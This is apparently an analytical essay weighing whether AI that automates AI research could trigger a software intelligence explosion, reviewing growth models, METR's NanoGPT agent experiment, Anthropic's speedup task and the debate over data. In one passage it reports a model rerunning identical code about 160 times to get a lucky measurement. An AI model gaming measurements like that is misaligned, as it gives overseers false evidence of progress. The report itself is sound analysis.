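If AI acquires taste late, human scientists will keep doing part of the research while AI labour becomes abundant. Tadepalli models this situation by assuming that AI can do a share α of research tasks and humans must do the rest. In the model, a capability improvement increases α, and an efficiency improvement lets the same chips supply more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of work on one holds up the whole project.

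As an illustration, take 100 human researchers and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. If AI supplies as much labour as X researchers and has more than enough for its own tasks, total research output is

R = 1 / [α²/X + (1 − α)²/100]

When there is less AI labour than that, humans also help with the automated tasks, and R is 100 + X. The table gives R in units of one researcher's output.

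| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 200 | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90 percent | 200 | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

Large gains in output require AI labour that is both cheaper and more capable. Cheaper AI labour moves the company from left to right, but in the first row output never exceeds 400, because the humans can't keep up with their half of the tasks. Greater capability moves the company down a column. In the first column this doesn't raise output, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

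The same holds for the growth rate. Each channel has its own r, and the lower one determines the pace in the long run, so progress accelerates only if both are above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff (0.92 by 0.86, in continuously compounded yearly rates) and gets an r of 1.07.

The capability estimate uses time horizons from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting capability estimate is 3.45, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck. Efficiency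 was the weaker channel in 80 percent of the simulations.

Both estimates have wide 95 percent intervals, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent of simulations that end in an explosion as a probability. The efficiency rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and one of its four sources, the gains that Gundlach and co-authors found to be independent of scale, is only 0.09 a year. With that value, the efficiency estimate would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion.

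The high capability figure assumes that AI masters research tasks in order of length, which Lambert would reject. An expert may need only an hour to decide which of two projects should get a month of computing, but that doesn't make the decision easy for AI. If such decisions made up a tenth of research and AI never learned to make them, the table's second row would apply permanently. Research output could still rise a hundredfold, far more than Lambert expects, before it reached the limit, but the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself.

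Tadepalli and AI Futures Project also treat superhuman taste very differently. In AI Futures Project's model, tenfold better taste makes all research ten times as productive. Tadepalli counts it as more labour on one kind of task, choosing experiments. If that task is a tenth of the work and the elasticity is again 0.5, a tenfold improvement raises total output by only about 15 percent, even after the company moves the spare workers to other tasks. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

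Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the multiplying version with an example. Suppose AI is brilliant at selecting experiments but bad at carrying them out, and carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time. A model that counts only time saved would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. But if each experiment teaches the company five times as much, progress can be five times as fast even if no time is saved. The multiplying version seems to describe the choice of experiments better, since a good choice also makes the coding and computing that follow more valuable. It applies only while much better experiments remain to be chosen, and neither model includes data on how many remain.

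## What more spending on AI researchers buys: METR's NanoGPT experiment

A company with automated researchers can run more copies of them or build a better model. The simple growth law treats extra copies as extra research. Human researchers can test this on today's systems by spending more and more on running one model and seeing whether its results keep improving.

METR (2026) tried this in *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July, using a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change almost everything except the chips and the target. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

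### How METR counted the costs

METR defines an AI agent's **expenditure horizon** as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. An agent here is a model that writes code and runs experiments on its own. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Together, the six records made training 9.8 percent faster and took about 142 hours, or roughly 14 hours per 1 percent speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for those six records. METR settled on 16 hours per 1 percent speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

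That price is probably too low. METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours METR counted for an average record. METR also left out the contestants' spending on chips, but this came to only a few thousand dollars each, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

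The price of a 1 percent gain barely changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Taken literally, this would put β near zero and r far above 1. METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range, and the estimates of hours are weak. In the contest's early months, when contestants mostly brought in known techniques, a 1 percent gain cost only about $200.

METR ran six models as agents, once each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had up to $10,000, five days and 32 chips. The budget covered running the model and the chips for its experiments. In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money went to the chips.

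### Small gains, then little more

The apparent gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final code again. The newest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 percent and 1 percent faster, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People working at METR's estimated rate would have gained 4 percent for $10,000. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3 percent when it reached its horizon, so the remaining two thirds of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points.

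This is a steep fall in returns rather than a proven ceiling. METR describes the newer models' gains as roughly logarithmic into the thousands of dollars, so that each doubling of spending adds a similar amount. The horizon also depends heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
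| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the price should include the missing hours of thought, the answer lies somewhere between the last two rows. The speed-ups stay at 1 to 1.5 percent whatever human work costs.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge into the official code, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the speed-ups were about 0.9 and 0.5 percent. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, but rejected tricks such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target error. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", which he thought would help less with other models. An improvement that works only on one small model doesn't contribute to a feedback loop, because it doesn't help build the next generation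 of AI researchers.

Each agent curve comes from a single run, which is a serious weakness. METR re-timed the solutions many times, which reduces measurement error, but another run of the same model might have found different solutions. The starting code already included some work by AI agents, which may have left less for new agents to find. METR also didn't test people working with agents, a combination that might do better than either alone.

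METR thinks its scaffolding was wasteful because the agents ran too many experiments. It expects better scaffolding to lower the cost of the gains without making them much larger. *Prime Agent* (2026) provides some support for this. It reports multi-day runs with three other models on a version of the contest that counts training steps, where the choice of scaffolding made little difference compared with the noise. The Decoder noted in its report on METR's study that newer models may matter more.

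### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had already described why agents might start fast and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks low apples cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a human picks slowly and can reach them all. If x is spending on humans and y is spending on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

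h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

The agent's reach, h, is the share of apples it could ever pick. The rates p and q measure how fast a dollar of human or agent work finds the apples within reach. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for reach, which has nothing to do with the λ in the growth law.)

If the workforce has only agents, x is zero. As y grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays at 1 − h, so agents alone can't pick more than the share h, however many there are. In the table's example, the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and finds those 20 times as fast per dollar as a human does (p = 0.01 and q = 0.2).

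| Spending, in arbitrary units | Human | Agent | Agent at half the price | Agent that reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Using cheaper agents, or more of them, gets a company to the plateau sooner, but only better agents raise the plateau. With these numbers, a company should spend its first 10.5 units on agents and everything after that on people, whether its total budget is 20 units or 2,000. The agents give it a one-time jump, and people then make progress at the same proportional rate as before. A company that had replaced all its people would have to wait for a better model to get past the plateau.

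The model also explains why an agent that does a week of human work can't do two weeks' work when the company runs it twice. The second run looks for the same apples. An agent should find more apples on a tree that only people have picked. As some evidence for this, Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to his training code and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11 percent. That is far more than METR's agents gained, though Karpathy's code was different and had probably been optimised less.

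The loop can sustain itself without people only if each generation of agents raises the next generation's reach by more than its own reach rose. Suppose a 10-point gain in reach uncovers improvements that add 5 points to the next generation's reach. At that ratio, later gains are 2.5 points, 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If the same 10 points led to 12, the gains would keep growing as long as there were enough improvements at the newly reachable level of difficulty. The outcome depends on how many moderately hard improvements remain, which nobody has measured.

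All of this applies to agents that can't do everything people can. With full automation, h is 1, the second term disappears, and an agent is a faster or cheaper human. Someone who expects a software explosion can therefore accept the whole model, but it weakens the idea that a company could cause one by running millions of copies of a limited system.

### More researchers or better ones

Cunningham and colleagues give a different rule for comparing more AI researchers with better ones. They treat effective AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by a power of their capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. With the exponents they cite, 0.15 to 0.3, one copy of a model that scores ten points higher does the work of 4.5 to 20 copies of the old one.

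Under this rule, enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one, whereas in the apple-picking model they can't. The exponents come from old estimates that combine two separate studies, so they can't settle the matter. But some results favour limited reach. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, cited in METR's 2026 survey of ways to measure AI ability, found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks, and more reliably, rather than by using less computing. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3 percent of what people would cost. If so, price isn't usually what stops models from completing more tasks.

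### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has a similar task that shows much larger gains. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives intermediate results of about 17 times for Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6.

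The two tasks start from very different code, which helps explain why one produced a speed-up of 52 times and METR's only 1.5 percent. Anthropic says the 52-times figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed. METR's agents started from code that skilled people had been improving for almost two years. In that contest, a 1 percent gain cost people about 12 times as much later on as it did at the beginning.

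The two human comparisons are also more similar than they look. At METR's wage, eight hours of human work cost $1,200, and Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 is equivalent to 22 hours. In both results, a good agent beats a person who has one working day. Anthropic doesn't report how a person would do with a month, or how much each model's result improves with more spending, so we can't tell from its task whether any one model had stopped improving.

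It does show rapid improvement from one model to the next. METR's runs support this, since the older models gained nothing and the newest had horizons in the thousands of dollars. Each new model may raise the plateau even if more spending on the old one would not. Frequent releases could then make overall progress look smooth.

So a sceptic can say that a huge workforce of copies of any model METR tested would probably be a poor substitute for human researchers. A proponent can answer that the models will soon improve, but still has to show that AI researchers will produce the better models, rather than people and growing computing power.

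Two small experiments provide a little evidence of this. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own code and kept the versions that did best on hidden tests. The best version matched or beat a strong research agent built by people, and the gains carried over to new kinds of task. However, Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, which developed the system, and improving an agent's code is much easier than training a better frontier model. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained a small base model to the level of its vendor's own finished version for about $12,000. They combined known methods, which is the kind of easy improvement that Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find.

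### How much a contest resembles frontier research

Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the speedrun, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to an earlier METR note on the contest (2026). By April 2026, AI systems had contributed to four speedrun records, each alongside a human. *Aster* (2026), a paper about one of those systems, lists speed-ups of 0.9 to 1.6 percent for three of the records. METR classed none of the four as deep, but says they don't look very different from recent human entries.

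Muon is a human idea, though, and many others may not work on larger models. Ideas in the contest are also unusually cheap to test, because a training run takes less than two minutes. At a frontier company, testing a change to the main training stage may cost millions of dollars in computing. METR expects cheap tests to be more common in post-training and in making finished models run efficiently, so agents should help sooner in those areas.

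An experiment at Anthropic came closer to open-ended research. Claude agents designed their own experiments to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week, and at METR's wage their time would have cost about $12,000. So on this problem the agents were still far ahead at a budget well above the speedrun's horizons. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

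Tasks with clear scores also tend to overstate AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's human thresholds on nearly all the research tasks in its system card, but Anthropic judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, because of weaknesses in taste and in checking its own work. In one case the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement, much as METR's weaker agents had mistaken noise for progress.

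Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and that Claude now excels at this kind of work. That may be true of many parts of research, but improving only some parts soon reaches a limit. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing. If agents improve one stage until it needs almost no computing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that stage adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". It continues only if AI also learns to improve the other stage.

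## How far software can improve on fixed hardware: Davidson and Houlden's estimate

A growth spurt ends when the part of the system that AI can improve has little room left for improvement. The same must eventually happen to software as a whole, even if AI can improve every part of it, because a chip can do only so many operations a second. No program could make a pocket calculator do the work of an expert scientist, for example. However high r is at the start, it has to fall below 1 before software reaches this limit on efficiency.

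Software efficiency can double about three times if its ceiling is ten times today's level, and 40 times if the ceiling is a trillion times today's level. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that training efficiency will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its ceiling when AI first fully automates research.

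### What the distance changes

Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their central guess is that this would make software progress eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. After that jump, the pace depends on r, which already allows for a fixed supply of experiment compute. They start r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assume that it falls by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

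The table applies Davidson and Houlden's formula to the first year after automation, assuming the eightfold jump and a software doubling time of three months before the jump. The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace. They attribute about half of that recent progress to software and half to growing compute.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 factors of ten away | 11 factors | 16 factors |
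|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 2.4 | 5.7 years | 10 years | 15 years |

The distance to the ceiling matters a great deal if r is well above 1, but not much otherwise. In the central case, an eightfold jump with no acceleration would give four years of progress, so the feedback loop adds less than half a year. At an r of 2.4, the company uses up nearly all the room for improvement within the year, so the ceiling determines how much progress it gets.

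Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges. In 57 percent of them, at least three years of progress, the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, happened in one year. In 18 percent, at least ten years of progress did. They rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless there is a major paradigm change or software can still improve by something like 30 factors of ten. They say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

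Some forecasts set no limit on how far software can improve. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency and capability keep responding to better technology at a constant rate, however advanced it gets. The 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations that end in an explosion are therefore an estimate of how often acceleration would continue if software could improve without limit.

### From human learning to the ceiling

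Davidson and Houlden reach their range in two steps, using human learning as an intermediate point. A person's brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations and that the trained system performs as well as a human expert when using the same amount of computing. People would then learn 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI. Because both figures are uncertain, they put the gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

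The second step is to ask how much better than a human a learner could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer | 3 to 10 times |
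| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The physical constraints include slow signals and synapses, the connections between brain cells, that can adjust only to what happens near them. Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or about 4 factors of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion, or about 14. Davidson and Houlden considered the top figure extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it from 14 factors of ten to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16.

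Davidson and Houlden note that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of progress. At the recent pace, the ceiling is 6 to 16 years away.

### The weakest steps

The first item in the table is the largest and has the most explicit calculation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network should train on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only a billion in 30 years, so by this rule it is far too large for its data. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that a better balance between size and data would save 4.5 factors of ten.

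Taken literally, this means that a network with roughly half a billion connections could match the whole brain if it had about ten times a person's experience. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a rule fitted to language models, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule. It is also unclear whether one second of sight, sound and touch should count as one piece of data.

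The other gains in the table are mostly guesses, and multiplying them assumes they don't overlap. In Gundlach and co-authors' small Transformer, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. Lowering the top of the range from 14 to 10 allows for some overlap, but no measurement supports the size of the correction.

Human learning suggests that someone could train a human-level system with far less compute, but an explosion requires a far more capable system from the same 10^28 operations. Davidson and Houlden treat the two as equivalent, which is right only if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in the past. They note that producing good enough training data might itself take a lot of compute.

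The distance to the ceiling also affects r. Davidson and Houlden lower their central estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expect software to cover about three of the roughly ten orders of magnitude to the ceiling by 2030. If the ceiling were six orders of magnitude away, the same reasoning would lower r to 0.85, and there would be no acceleration. If it were sixteen away, r would be about 1.4. But their simulations draw r and the distance independently, so they probably understate the chances of a fizzle and of a very large explosion.

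The conversion into years depends on how fast progress has been. If software alone improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and compute adds another factor of about three, the same distance to the ceiling equals only 4 to 11 years of progress at that rate.

Ord lists several limits that could stop an explosion before software is as good as it could be. Neural networks may fall well short of the best possible software for a given chip, the available data may lack information that some skills require, or the first system may have flaws that its successors inherit. Davidson and Houlden's figure is therefore better read as an estimate of the maximum possible improvement than as a forecast of how much improvement an explosion would produce. They say that r might fall much sooner than they assume, because many of the remaining gains need huge experiments, or that it might hardly fall until software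 is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

### What past gains can show

Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, a millionfold gain on fixed chips, would be unprecedented. They say one reason for scepticism is that they knew of no measured gain much larger than the hundredfold one Epoch AI had found for GPT-2 over three years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Ho's estimate for language models is larger, at 22,000-fold, but much of that gain depended on bigger training runs.

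The record shows only that the ceiling in 2019 was at least 700 times above the software of the time. It doesn't show how much room is left, because progress can stay steady until shortly before it has to stop. For example, a program that uses an eighth of a chip's capacity and doubles its efficiency every year will reach the limit after three years, but its progress over the first two years would look the same if the limit were much higher.

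A slowdown wouldn't prove that software is near its limit either, because a shortage of experiments or good researchers could also cause one. The GPT-2 figure measures how cheaply developers can reach a modest, fixed level of ability, so it is weak evidence of how much more ability they could get from a very large training run. The best evidence that software has room to improve is still the human brain, which apparently learns with much less computing than today's systems use.

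### Growth spurts

Some parts of AI software have limits that engineers can calculate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50 percent of the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI rewriting it is.

The case of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve, also has a simple formula. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, their costs are 1/A₁ and 1/A₂, and the overall efficiency A follows

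1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both efficiencies start at 2, each process costs 0.5, the total cost is 1, and A is 1. The table shows what happens when AI improves only the second process.

| Improvement in A₂ | Total cost | Overall efficiency A | Effect on A of a further 1 percent gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 percent |
| 10 times | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.09 percent |
| 100 times | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01 percent |
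| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | none |

Most of the possible saving comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that the feedback loop is weak, because better AI does almost nothing to improve the next AI. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, overall efficiency could keep accelerating only if each 1 percent gain in A₂ directly made further gains in A₂ come more than 2 percent faster. That would mean ideas were getting much easier to find.

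This makes Davidson and Houlden's range look demanding. If AI doesn't improve processes that account for a thousandth of the original cost, the overall gain can't exceed a thousandfold. A millionfold gain requires AI to improve practically everything. Cunningham and colleagues, like METR, expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, but several of Davidson and Houlden's largest gains come from better data and learning algorithms, which are harder to check.

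The argument is strongest against partial automation, but Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can do all of the research, so it can work on every process. Their scenario would still slow down if one necessary process could be improved only a little and couldn't be replaced. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this will happen, and they say even a temporary period of self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

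### Limits on speed

Even if software still has plenty of room to improve, progress may be slow because some steps take time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If runs kept taking that long, a company could complete at most four consecutive runs a year, and each would have to produce about a year's worth of progress to match the central case in the first table.

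A company could instead keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient software to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either could go. Davidson and Houlden tested the second option by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In an accelerating case, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software, and they add a sixth to make up for the shorter runs. Their results barely changed, but only because they assume that better software can always shorten a run.

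Research also has steps that must happen in order, which the usual growth law ignores. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, the law implies that every thousandfold increase in the number of AI researchers makes progress eight times as fast, without limit.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. This technology includes simulators that run many tests at once and systems that divide work among AI agents. Copies of one AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without training, but he expects this to raise the limit rather than remove it.

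The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. Historical estimates of r can't distinguish these cases, because human research teams have rarely been large enough to reach the limit.

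Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, and his argument doesn't apply to gains from smarter researchers. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. METR's experiment didn't test this, because it varied how much a single agent could spend.

Ord studies how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the **generation time**. It could be seconds for an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, months for a new way of training models, and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the rest improves too.

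Ord thinks it very likely that rounds have a minimum length, which would rule out infinite capability. Even without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time only if they shortened quickly enough. If the first takes a year and each takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. But if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit.

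The next table shows how much a minimum round length would matter. The first round takes three months. Each round doubles training efficiency, and each takes 10 percent less time than the one before until rounds reach that minimum. The ceiling on efficiency is 11 factors of ten above the starting point, or about 37 doublings.

| Shortest possible round | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3 months, so rounds never get shorter | 9 years |
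| 1 month | 3.9 years |
| 1 week | 2.6 years |
| No minimum | 2.4 years |

A minimum of one week delays arrival at the ceiling by only about a month, while a minimum of three months turns the explosion into steady exponential growth.

Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. AI would first shorten the rounds, and growth would outpace any exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would continue at a very fast but constant rate, then level off as capability approached its limit. The total gain could still be enormous, because capability might double many times at that constant rate.

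## Whether self-improvement in a laboratory spreads to other work: the dispute over data

Most of the calculations so far treat capability as a single quantity, which implies that a system that gets better at AI research also gets better at medicine, engineering and running a business. If that is wrong, a company could automate its research, pass the threshold for acceleration and end up with a system that is excellent at AI research but ordinary at most other work.

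### The Goodhart singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks that AI researchers working in isolation would produce models that did better and better on the company's internal tests, without matching gains in the outside world. The researchers would have only those tests for judging whether a new model was better. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

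The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems get good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because for most tasks there are no examples to learn from.
4. Simulated practice wouldn't solve it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

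To support the first step, Reed points to how uneven today's models are. They can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. Companies also seem to add skills one at a time. At Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for AI, an engineer may spend a week fixing a single weakness in a leading model. Lambert similarly observes in Interconnects that researchers solve a field when they focus on it, and that skills only sometimes spread to other fields.

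The second and third steps depend on what the internet contains. Public code is a record of programming itself, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed says Claude writes compelling strategy tips for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed guesses that if companies had to build today's coding models without the internet, people would have to spend tens of billions of hours producing the data.

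The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Even if practice matters and a company lacks the data, it could get around the problem with a good simulator or a system that learns very quickly.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation would fail. One is that AI researchers can't tell whether a simulation is any good if they don't understand the task. Even in coding, METR found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass a benchmark's tests. The other comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they buy, so some of the information a business needs doesn't exist until its product is on sale. Hayek's point is true, but it also applies to human founders, and experienced ones presumably still do better than novices. It limits what an isolated system could know on its first day in business more than how skilled it could be.

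A stronger objection is that if a system could master an unfamiliar job within days, the missing practice data would cause only a short delay. Reed replies that researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems. That seems too strong, because a company could keep whole subjects out of a model's training and measure how quickly the model learns them. It is much less clear that a model that quickly learns games or unfamiliar programming languages would also quickly learn to work in a hospital.

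Reed makes an exception for coding, where text is the work itself. The argument therefore leaves open whether the software feedback loop could sustain itself. Reed denies that such a loop would quickly produce a system better than people at everything.

### Better data or better algorithms

Reed's case is stronger if past software progress came mainly from data that people collected rather than from better methods. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it did, and that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress", the gains that extra compute doesn't explain.

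His main example is that Qwen3, a family of open models, performs far better than the older Llama 2 family despite having almost the same design and training method. Millidge attributes this mostly to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently in large part from the leading AI companies. Some of that data now consists of practice environments, such as near-perfect copies of the Amazon and Airbnb websites.

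Millidge bases the claim mostly on experience and says it is "theoretically just vibes". The comparison is also flawed because Qwen3 trained on more data as well as better data.

Ho reached a similar view in his review for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at his estimate of tenfold software progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in design explain such a gain. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may explain part of it. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress,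 so he isn't convinced that these factors account for the whole estimated gain.

Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. The experiment combined seven model recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data did, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest recipe did. Measured in doublings, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain.

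The experiment left out the two improvements to which Gundlach and co-authors attributed most of the progress: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of text. It started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and chose the best balance separately for every recipe. This may explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other.

The models were also tiny. Small models benefit greatly from carefully filtered text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Design improvements may matter more in large training runs, partly because they stop those runs from failing. "Better data" also partly means data that suits the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than a much smaller set of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice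 questions in plain English. The ranking might have been different on a programming test.

### Whether AI could make the data

If software progress is mostly data progress, a software-only explosion needs a growing supply of good data as well as good ideas. That supply may run short because the web is finite and people can filter the same pages only so many times. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a debate with Greenblatt, Patel says he has long expected a shortage of data from human experts to hold back self-improvement.

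The experts' work is also missing from the usual estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI counts the company's staff and chips but not the people who write training examples for outside suppliers. Adding them might hardly change the result, since Millidge's guess is that spending on data has been growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as compute. But after automation, the experts' work would no longer grow with the AI workforce, so r would overstate the strength of the loop unless AI could take over that work too.

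AI may well be able to take over much of the work of improving data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Greenblatt, who says that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping the best. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering text gives a one-time gain, but they think AI could help design new practice environments. Ho suggests that better environments alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. This route could also avoid the objection that software improvements need ever larger training runs, though he adds that the benefits of better data may depend on scale too.

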